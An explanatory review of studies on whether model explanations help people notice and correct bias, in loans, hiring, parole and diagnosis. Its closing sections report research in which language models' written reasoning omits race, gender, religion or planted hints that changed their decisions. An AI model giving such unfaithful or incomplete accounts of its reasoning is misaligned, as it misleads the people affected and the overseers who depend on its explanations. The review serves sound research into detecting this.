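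They accept that intuition could in principle expose a model's mistakes, as Chacha Chen's team proposed, but note that wrong predictions often come with plausible explanations and correct predictions with bad ones. A reader who rejects a prediction because "Chicago" is highlighted may be rejecting a correct answer, and still has to judge the review from scratch. Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that it is too strict to require that people be able to check the answer. An explanation that does not reveal the answer can still help people make better use of what they know, for instance by indicating that the model is unreliable.

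Experiments on other tasks suggest that everyday knowledge matters, but they don't isolate its effect. Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, reports that on the hard task of telling dog breeds apart, people who saw attribution maps did worse than the model alone. People did better than the model in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), which gave 42 participants a deliberately poor model of bicycle rentals. The model predicted, for example, more demand in high winds. Participants saw charts of each feature's contribution and practised on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases, their average error was 99 rentals, against 121 for the model. They also identified the regions where the model made its largest errors 33% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. But everyone saw the charts, so the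 improvement might have come entirely from the feedback and from knowing that people don't like cycling in high winds.

A larger experiment did include a group without explanations. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to estimate house prices, then revise their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. They disguised two of the six features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so participants had little idea what they meant. When the model used all six features, its prediction alone reduced participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points, and its prediction with SHAP values reduced it by 5.88.

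A third version also highlighted the features through which the model could add most to what people already knew, which the researchers identified using true prices and other people's unaided guesses. This version reduced the error by 6.94 points. The gain is modest, and the researchers had designed the task so that the model had information participants could not interpret. The result is consistent with the second theorem, because the successful explanation drew on correct answers and human judgements as well as on the model.

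## Do people who see explanations notice bias and correct for it?

A judge may notice from an explanation that a model uses race, but to correct for it, the judge must also decide the right cases differently. Researchers measure noticing by asking people how fair a model is, and they measure correction by comparing the decisions people make with and without an explanation. An explanation can increase noticing while making correction worse, or the reverse.

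### What makes people call a model unfair

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) studied only whether people notice bias. The researchers trained a simple model on the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute, with race as an input alongside age, type of charge, and adult and juvenile convictions. In September 2018, 160 online workers each read about six defendants and guessed whether each one would reoffend. They then saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the software had made the prediction fairly. The researchers did not ask them to guess again, so the study can't show whether anyone would have changed their guess. The 200-person study of planted signals had the same limitation, since it asked people only whether they would recommend a model.

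Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What the participant read |
|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for the weight of each feature in the model |
| Demographic | For each value of each feature, the share of past defendants with the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which change to this defendant's details would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | The share of past defendants with identical details who had the predicted outcome |

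For two of each participant's six defendants, changing only the defendant's race reversed the model's prediction. These predictions relied directly on race, and the sensitivity explanation showed this explicitly. All were close calls, with the model's confidence averaging 52%. Participants rated these predictions less fair than the others, and the difference was larger with the two kinds of explanation that concern a particular defendant than with the two that describe the model or its data in general.

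Some participants judged a second model, which the researchers had trained on data altered to reduce racial bias. Its weight on being African American was −0.036, compared with 0.177 in the first model, and participants rated it fairer.

But a third of the participants thought it was fair to use race to predict crime, or had no view. They did not rate the original model less fair than the altered one, and it did not bother them to read that a different race would have changed the prediction. The sensitivity explanation lowered fairness ratings only among people who objected to using race. This fits the earlier argument that an explanation can show people the model's rule but not the norm that the rule breaks.

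The evidence for this is modest. The sensitivity explanation differed significantly from the others only after the researchers controlled for people's views on race. They also asked about those views after participants had judged the six cases, which could have influenced the answers.

Other results show why a fairness rating is a poor measure of bias. Case-based explanations tended to get lower ratings than general ones for the same model. People who trusted machine learning rated predictions as even fairer when they saw a general explanation. Some participants rated the model lower because it left out facts they wanted, such as how long ago the earlier convictions were, an omission unrelated to race.

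### Gender and women's colleges in loan decisions

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) measured both whether people noticed bias and whether they corrected for it. The 350 online participants, all in the United States, predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loan data came from the lending website Prosper and didn't include gender, because US law bars lenders from considering it. The researchers therefore gave each applicant an invented gender, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time.

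Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college such as Bryn Mawr. All the universities were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so gender was the only basis for the model to favor some over others. No other feature on the form was a strong proxy for gender.

In each round, participants judged five women and five men with the help of a model. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, a parity ratio of 0.67. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A participant who otherwise agreed with the model could have reached exact parity by accepting one more woman.

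About three fifths of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The model was linear, so the chart was faithful. Nobody mentioned fairness to the participants until they had finished the first round. They then rated from 1 to 5 whether the AI had been fair across genders, and ticked their reasons for disagreeing with it. The table gives the difference that the charts made:

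| Effect of showing the chart | Gender on the form | University on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness, 1 to 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| People who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Parity of people's own decisions | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men accepted | −4 points (not significant) | No change |

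The charts helped people notice direct bias, but not bias that came through a proxy. In both cases, they made people's decisions less fair. When gender was on the form, the 13-point fall was equivalent to two in three participants each turning down one more woman, even though participants had just become much more likely to call the model unfair.

The participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Without a chart, people judged universities by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With a chart, some took their view of a university from the model, and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". A person who sees a long red bar beside an unfamiliar name can easily take it as information about the college, even without any hostility to women's colleges.

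When the chart included gender, many people wrote that they were trying to ignore it. To do so properly, they had to subtract its contribution from the score. Suppose an applicant's gender contributes −0.3 and the other features add up to +0.2. The total is −0.1, so the model predicts late repayment, but without gender the total would be positive. Someone who looks at the whole chart and sees more red than blue will agree with the model. Goyal and colleagues describe participants who agreed with the model in such cases even after learning that it was biased.

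The scoring may also have hidden some participants' reluctance, because it counted a "neutral" answer as agreeing with the model. People who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to accept her or answer "neutral". If the model had rejected her, someone who noticed the bias and answered "neutral" was counted as rejecting her too. This might explain part of the fall in parity when the form showed gender. It is a less plausible explanation for universities, where people hadn't noticed the bias.

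The charts also raised accuracy, by 4 points when the form listed gender and by 2 points when it listed university. This was partly because the researchers had built the data so that women were less likely to repay. Gender was therefore a protected attribute but not a spurious one, and following a model that used it made people more accurate. For the same reason, a participant who accepted more women to make up for the bias would usually be somewhat less accurate.

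### Telling people about the bias and the proxy

After the first round, Goyal and colleagues told every participant that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, and explained the 80% rule. Some of those who had seen universities also got a chart of how strongly each university was associated with men or women. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcode for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

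The table shows how ratings and decisions changed between the rounds. A dagger marks changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What people saw and learned | Change in fairness rating | Change in parity |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, no charts; told of the bias | −0.29 | +0.09 |
| University, no charts; told of the bias | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| University, no charts; told of the bias and the proxy | −0.42† | +0.06 |
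| Gender, with charts; told of the bias | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| University, with charts; told of the bias | −0.43† | +0.10† |
| University, with charts; told of the bias and the proxy | −0.66† | +0.16† |

Without charts, learning about both the bias and the women's colleges made people rate the model as less fair, but their decisions changed too little to show that they were correcting for the bias. With charts, the same information changed both their ratings and their decisions. The share of women they accepted rose by 10 percentage points, and they accepted about as many men as before.

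Full disclosure raised parity more for people who had charts, but they had started from a lower level. In the university groups, the charts lowered parity by 0.10 and full disclosure then raised it by 0.16, a net gain of about 0.06 over people who had neither. Full disclosure without charts also raised parity by 0.06. In a direct comparison, parity was only 0.03 higher among people who had both charts and full disclosure than among people who had neither, and the difference was not significant. Disclosure seems to have reversed the drop caused by the charts, and the charts added nothing to its benefit.

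Goyal and colleagues accept this. They recommend explanations and disclosure to help people notice bias, but did not find that the two together made decisions fairer than neither did. The experiment also can't show that disclosure alone works. The groups without charts had only 45 to 51 people each, compared with 68 or 69 in the groups with charts, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

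The comparison between the two rounds also lacks a control group, because everyone learned about the model's bias before the second round. Practice or the survey question about fairness across genders could also have changed people's decisions. The comparison between the university groups avoids this problem, because only some of them got the list of women's colleges. With charts, parity rose by 0.06 more among people who got the list than among those who didn't, but that difference is within the margin of error.

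The participants' comments show that people can know about a bias in general without knowing which decision to change. One participant who had learned of the bias, but not of the link between universities and gender, thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and still couldn't work out from the chart whether the prediction was biased. Others couldn't remember which universities were for women. Some trusted the model, including one who wrote that if it was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". In the university groups, people who trusted AI more at the start were less likely to notice the bias.

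### Overruling the model without finding its mistakes

In the loan experiment, the unfairness was a gap in acceptance rates, which a participant could reduce by accepting almost any woman. Reducing errors is harder, because it requires knowing which predictions are wrong.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Every participant saw the same 14 biographies with the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlighted words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models, one for each vocabulary,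 and the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed.

This design separates the explanation from the quality of the recommendations. The recommendations were right for eight people and wrong for six. All six errors followed the stereotype, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

People who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.53 among those who saw the job-related words. The first group had reason to object to the words, but both groups saw the same recommendations. A company could therefore make its model seem fairer by changing the highlighted words without changing the model's decisions.

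Participants who rated the AI least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated it most fair overruled 31%. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when they saw gendered highlights than when they saw job-related ones.

Explanations did not make people better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. People were 59.5% accurate without an explanation, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, but the differences were not significant. The gendered highlights led them to reject both correct and incorrect recommendations. In the fake-review experiments, following the model raised people's accuracy because the model was much better at the task than they were, but here someone who followed every recommendation would have been right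 only 57% of the time.

Even so, the gendered highlights made error rates more equal between women and men. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but 22% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights, the gap fell to about 10 points. With job-related highlights, it grew, because participants followed more of the stereotyped recommendations.

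Errors can become more equal even if nobody gets better at finding them. Suppose a model labels 200 women as teachers, when 100 are teachers and 100 are professors. A reader who suspects bias overrules 20 of these labels at random, which on average corrects 10 mistakes and creates 10 new ones. Accuracy stays the same, but the share of these women professors who are mislabeled falls from 100% to 90%.

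Overruling labels at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average here only because half of the labels were wrong, as were half of those for the women whom Schoeffer and colleagues' model labelled as teachers. If the model were right about 160 of the 200 women, overruling 20 at random would correct about 4 mistakes and create about 16. One might still accept the extra mistakes to spread errors more evenly, but that isn't what people usually hope for when they have a human check a model.

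Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that a low fairness rating predicts how often people overrule a model, but not whether they overrule it in the right cases. They also warn that people may follow biased recommendations more closely when an explanation shows them only innocuous words. Such an explanation can be accurate even if the model is biased, because a model that never uses pronouns may still make stereotyped mistakes.

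### Whether the influence lasts

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), Wang, Liang and Yin examined what people do while they have access to a biased model and after they lose access to it. Participants acted as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York, using listings from Airbnb. A bid succeeded if it was at least the host's secret asking price, and the participant earned half of what remained of the client's budget, so the best strategy was to guess the asking price and bid just above it. After excluding people who failed attention checks or bid implausibly low, the researchers had 459 participants.

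Among listings in the data with similar size, reviews and neighbourhood, Black hosts charged about $135 on average and white hosts about $162. The researchers trained two models to predict prices, one free to use this difference and one constrained to keep its predictions nearly equal across races. Some participants saw only a model's prediction, others also saw each feature coloured by its SHAP value, and a control group had no model. For the less constrained model, the colours consistently showed that being Black lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount.

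The researchers measured fairness by dividing each bid by the client's budget, then subtracting the average for white hosts from the average for Black hosts. A negative number means Black hosts received lower bids on average, relative to the client's budget.

| Median gap in bids, as a share of the budget | All ten listings | Two listings that differed mainly in the host's race |
|---|---|---|
| Less biased model | −0.004 | −0.008 |
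| More biased model | −0.082 | −0.032 |
| Without explanations | −0.011 | 0 |
| With explanations | −0.023 | −0.036 |

The more biased model led people to bid less for Black hosts' listings. Explanations also widened the gap in bids. With explanations, the median gap between two nearly identical listings comes to about $7 on a $200 budget. The participants were still less biased than the model they were using.

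Wang and colleagues also measured how far a model pulled each bid away from what people would have offered on their own:

influence = (bid − average bid in the control group) / (model's prediction − average bid in the control group)

If people without a model bid $120 on average, the model predicts $100 and a participant bids $110, the model's influence is 0.5. When a prediction was below what people would otherwise have bid, the more biased model influenced bids to Black hosts more than bids to white hosts. With the less biased model, this difference was close to zero. Explanations also seemed to increase the difference, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. So people's bids were unequal partly because the predictions were unequal, and partly because people followed low predictions more readily when the host was Black.

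Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the racial difference look like a real pattern in the market. They did not report whether participants noticed the bias, so this is a guess. Participants may instead have understood the explanations, noticed the bias and used it to make money. Black hosts did ask for less in these data, and the payment scheme rewarded anyone who bid accordingly.

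Participants then bid on ten more listings without a model. The gaps between the groups were no longer significant, regardless of which model participants had used or whether they had seen explanations. Goyal and colleagues mistakenly cite this experiment as evidence that the unfairness continued after the AI was gone. But the result doesn't prove that biased models have no lasting effect. Participants had used the model for only ten bids and didn't learn whether those bids had succeeded until the end, so they had little reason to imitate it. A loan officer who works with the same model for years might come to do so.

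### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

The people in these experiments were mostly amateurs at the task. Experts might be better at recognising an irrelevant feature because they know which features are relevant. In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the predictions the clinicians saw came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

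| Help from the model | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Heat maps on the X-rays reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased models by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error was about 5 points either way, so the true benefit could be moderately larger. But even with the heat maps, clinicians were much less accurate than they had been without any model, so they mostly failed to correct the biased predictions. These accuracy results don't show whether clinicians noticed anything odd in the heat maps and followed the model anyway.

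### Charts that show the bias itself

A feature attribution leaves the reader to work out whether the model is unfair. An alternative is to show a measure of the unfairness with each decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that people shown charts of this measure made more equal decisions than people working alone. If the finding holds, it is the most encouraging result so far.

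The 48 participants were Americans without expertise in parole, half of them Black and half white. They decided whether to grant parole to people whose records came from the Florida data. The researchers reassigned race and sex so that every criminal history was equally common in each group. Each participant made decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which racial group the bias harmed, and how much each feature contributed to it. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

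The study did not use an AI. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that they carried no information about who had reoffended, and they generated the charts at random. This let them control what people saw, but it meant the charts could not help anyone identify a biased recommendation. The charts could only help by making people more careful in general.

The researchers measured racial bias as the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, and measured gender bias the same way. A decision was accurate if the participant denied parole to someone who went on to reoffend or granted it to someone who did not. The average gap fell steadily from one condition to the next, but the number of decisions rose.

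| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap to expect from chance alone | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |

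The last row is calculated for an imaginary, unbiased participant who has a 60% chance of being right about every candidate, whatever their race or sex. But with only four Black and four white candidates, one extra mistake in either group changes the gap by 25 points, compared with about 6 points when each group has 16. Because the measure ignores the direction of the gap, these chance differences don't cancel out in the average over participants.

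If p is the chance of being right and n is the number of decisions about each group, the average gap from chance is roughly

√(4p(1 − p) / (πn))

This gives 28, 20 and 14 points for the three conditions. Counting the possible outcomes exactly gives the slightly lower figures in the table.

The observed gaps are no larger than an unbiased participant would produce, and most are somewhat smaller. That can happen if some candidates are easier to judge than others. If people are right 80% of the time about half of the candidates and 40% of the time about the rest, their average accuracy is 60%, but chance produces smaller gaps than it would if all candidates were equally hard to judge. The decline across the conditions therefore looks like what asking more questions would produce. The gap by sex also fell by more than half, although the charts were about race.

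Daish and colleagues anticipated this objection. Before the study, they used a simulation with synthetic data to check whether the different numbers of decisions would distort the results, and they report that the added variability was not significant. They give no figures, and their finding is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. With 48 unbiased participants, the average gap should be about 13 points larger for 8 decisions than for 32, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. That difference would usually be significant in an ordinary statistical test. The amount by which the gaps varied across participants also closely matches chance. For race, the standard deviation was 22 points for people working alone and 10 with the charts, compared with 22 and 11 expected by chance.

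The paper's other main result has a similar weakness. When participants worked alone, an average of 45% of the people they denied parole had gone on to reoffend, compared with 63% when they had the charts. But exactly half of the candidates had reoffended, and participants were right 60% of the time, so correct denials must have outnumbered wrong ones. Across all the decisions made alone, then, more than 50% of the people denied parole must have reoffended. The 45% figure can arise only from averaging each participant's percentage, and some participants may have denied parole to very few people or to nobody. Such extreme cases are more common when a participant makes 8 decisions than when they make 32.

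The charts could still have produced a real improvement that these numbers don't show. It was also sensible for the researchers to ignore the direction of each gap, because otherwise one person's bias against Black candidates would cancel another's bias against white candidates. They could have avoided the problem by using the same number of decisions in every condition.

Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown on the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the system's usability 65 out of 100 with the charts and 73 without them. They agreed with the AI on 56.6% of decisions with the charts and 58.9% with only its recommendations, which is not a significant difference.

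The experiment allowed a comparison without the problem of unequal numbers, because half of each participant's 32 charts showed high bias and half showed low bias. If people were using the charts to correct for bias, they should have overruled the AI more often when the chart showed high bias. Daish and colleagues report only the overall rate of agreement with the AI, not the rates for high-bias and low-bias charts separately.

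## Do language models mention race and other suspect cues when they explain themselves?

A lender that uses a language model can ask it why it turned an applicant down. The reply is easier to read than a chart of SHAP values, but it comes from a different process. An attribution method calculates its numbers from the model's outputs or gradients, so a formula ties a SHAP value to what the model does, even though people can misread it. The model generates a written reason as it does any other text, a word or so at a time, based on which words are likely to come next, and developers train it to write things that people approve of. No step in this process checks the reason against the computation that led to the decision.

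If a model gives its decision first, a reason it writes afterwards can't have influenced that decision. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. The answer then depends on the reasoning, but also on the original input, which still contains the applicant's name. The name can affect the answer directly or through the arguments the model includes in its reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and paraphrased it to see whether the answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks but very little in others. Larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

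### Stereotypes that the explanation leaves out

Research on this problem largely starts with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Turpin, Michael and colleagues published in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their explanations. The team also asked questions about pairs of people without giving enough evidence to single out either one. The models tended to pick the person who fitted a social stereotype and justified the choice with other details from the question.

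In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example modelled on that test. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people with different strengths, aged 54 and 26, was better qualified to be a nurse. They asked the original question 100 times, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again.

| | Older candidate is the man | Older candidate is the woman |
|---|---|---|
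| Model chose the older candidate | 26% | 70% |
| Explanations that cited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cited gender | 0% | 0% |

When the older candidate was a man, one explanation favoured his rival for her problem-solving skills. When the older candidate was a woman, another explanation favoured her for her age and experience. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't read the other.

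Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure. The effect of a feature is how far the answers shift when an editor changes only that feature. If P is the original share of each answer and P′ is the share after the change, the shift is

Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)]

averaged over the possible changes. For gender in the nurse question, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. A change that moved the first share only from 26% to 30% would score 0.004. Faithfulness is then the correlation, across the features in a question, between these effects and how often the explanations cite each feature. Gender lowers it here because it has a large effect and no citations. A single question has only a few features, which makes the correlation unstable, so the researchers pool information across questions.

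### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They used real résumés and changed only the signals of race and gender, such as the name. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. When the prompt was short and simple, these instructions kept the gaps between groups under about 2 percentage points.

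The gaps in interview rates grew when the prompt looked more like a real hiring task. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture raised the racial gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 points to 11. The largest gaps reached 12 points. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed language about diversity from one company's description.

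Asking models to reason before deciding sometimes reduced racial bias. Three leading models of the time favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for only a yes-or-no answer. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o read it, but neither check found a justification that mentioned them. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the race or gender signal reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

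Some of the 63 reversals may have come from small changes in wording, which can tip a close decision, but the 10-point gap means that race or gender caused others. The instructions against bias may also help explain why the models didn't cite race as a reason for their decisions, because doing so would have shown that they had violated the prompt. Models might behave differently without such instructions, though an employer would probably include them.

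Several models also responded to college affiliation, which can be a proxy for race. When résumés had no names, these models favoured one listing an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black colleges, over one listing Georgetown or Emory. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, so this alone doesn't prove that the models were inferring race.

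The remedy that Karvonen and Marks tried ignores the written reasoning and edits the model's internals. At each layer, a network represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts about Black candidates and over prompts about white candidates, and used the difference to find a direction u that tracks race. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a résumé, the method replaces each list v with

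v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the groups average 2 and 4 along u, the edit moves every candidate to 3, whatever their name. The same edit for gender uses a second direction. In four models whose internals are public, the edits reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. They also shrank the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction from other signals in invented scenarios. This supports the view that race was involved. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A company that rents a model over the internet can't make this edit because it has no access to the internals.

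### Searching for influences that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect the decision.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes or reverses it.
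3. The model under test reasons about each version and accepts or rejects it.
4. A statistical test checks whether reversed decisions go one way more often than the other.
5. Another language model checks whether the reasoning in the reversed cases cites the feature. If more than 30% of it does, the researchers drop the feature, since the model has mentioned it.

They ran this on seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how many models had an unstated bias of each kind, and how much that bias changed acceptance rates.

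| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other features | Size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Spanish ability | 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | English proficiency, formal tone, religion | 1.5–6.0 |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None | 2.6–6.0 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race effect favoured minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave it to others to judge which shifts are unfair. For example, a lender may have a reason to care about an application's tone, though the applicant might still want to know that it counted.

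In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but in the model's reasoning the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem in one version and was outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

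That 12.4% needs a better comparison than 100%. The published effect and p-value imply that about 350 decisions reversed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were close calls that any small edit might have tipped, about 130 of the 220 probably were too. Religion would then explain only about 90 of the 350 reversals, and a perfectly honest model would cite it in about a quarter of them. This would still be below the 30% limit, so the method could flag a model that explained itself perfectly. The observed rate is about half of what honesty would require on this estimate. (Religion may also have hurt some applicants and helped others, in which case the honest rate would be higher.)

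A model can also cite a feature without admitting that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok counted an applicant's background as adding diversity, but in loan decisions it called such facts irrelevant. The method counts such a dismissal as citing the feature. A model that wrote "race played no part" and then acted on race would therefore be counted as disclosing race, even though its denial would leave a reader worse off than if it hadn't mentioned race at all.

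To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain features, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. It can still miss any feature that the proposing model doesn't propose, and some rewritten applications may also differ in unintended ways.

### Predicting reoffending

Language models sometimes cite race openly when predicting crime. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025), small Llama models predicted whether defendants in the Florida data would reoffend. The prompt listed race as an attribute, whereas the hiring prompts usually only hinted at it. The model wrote 32 separate chains of reasoning for each defendant. In one chain about a young Black man with no prior charges, it cited higher reoffending rates in his demographic group and called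 him high risk. In another chain about him, it called age, race and sex "neutral factors" and concluded that he was low risk.

A single model can give opposite accounts of how it treats race, so a person who reads only one of them learns little about the other 31. An explanation that cites race also doesn't show how much race mattered. In a different case, the chain of thought included a statement that African American defendants were at higher risk, but the model still rated the defendant low risk.

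Hall and colleagues trained a second model to score the fairness of each step in a chain of reasoning, then gave fairer chains more weight in a vote. A chain with an average score r got a weight proportional to exp(r/0.2). The two chains about the young man scored 0.931 and 0.699, so the neutral one counted about 3.2 times as much. In experiments on this dataset, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, without a loss of accuracy. The wording of the reasoning therefore gave some indication of which decisions produced the gap, even if it didn't reliably explain any one of them.

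*BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, on 500 cases of the same kind. The share of actual reoffenders the model identified differed by 14 percentage points between Black and white defendants, compared with 20 points for COMPAS in ProPublica's figures. As with COMPAS, a gap in error rates doesn't show that the model relied on race directly.

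They also asked another language model to read only the reasoning and rate how likely it was to lead to bias. Its ratings correlated at 0.38 with each case's contribution to the racial gap. This correlation may overstate how well the ratings detect racial bias, because a case contributes to the gap only if the first model predicted reoffending. A model that tended to give higher bias ratings to reasoning with a harsh conclusion could produce a positive correlation without detecting anything about race.

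The same paper has stronger evidence from a benchmark of questions about social groups. Of about 125,000 answers from two Qwen models, 0.72% were wrong and matched a stereotype. Openly stereotyped reasoning did not significantly predict these answers overall, but it did when the question lacked the information to settle the answer. The best predictor was repeated second-guessing, in which the model kept returning to the same options. Screening reasoning only for offensive generalisations would therefore miss many of the biased answers.

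### Hints in the prompt

Researchers can't be sure how much race or gender affected a given answer, so they also test models with planted hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one option, and keep the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then measure how often the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in those cases.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and information in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not evidence that a model has disclosed the hints it used.

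Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of attempts. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models mentioned a hint that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and the user's own suggestion 53.9% of the time. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

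Young found that three automatic ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, so small differences in these rates between models, or between Young's figures and Anthropic's, may not be meaningful.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. This may be the most relevant result for someone who receives an explanation. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgements. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a loan applicant who sees only the answer misses any acknowledgement that appears only in the reasoning.

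Young describes another experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 received hints on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern holds elsewhere, models may rarely acknowledge using spurious features, since a cue like "Chicago" helps the model on its training data.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed, and that argument might then determine the answer. The reasoning would be accurate but incomplete. This is a fair point about exam questions, but it is less reassuring in hiring. If an applicant's name determined which of their weaknesses the model focused on, the applicant would still want to know that.

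### What happens when training penalises the admission

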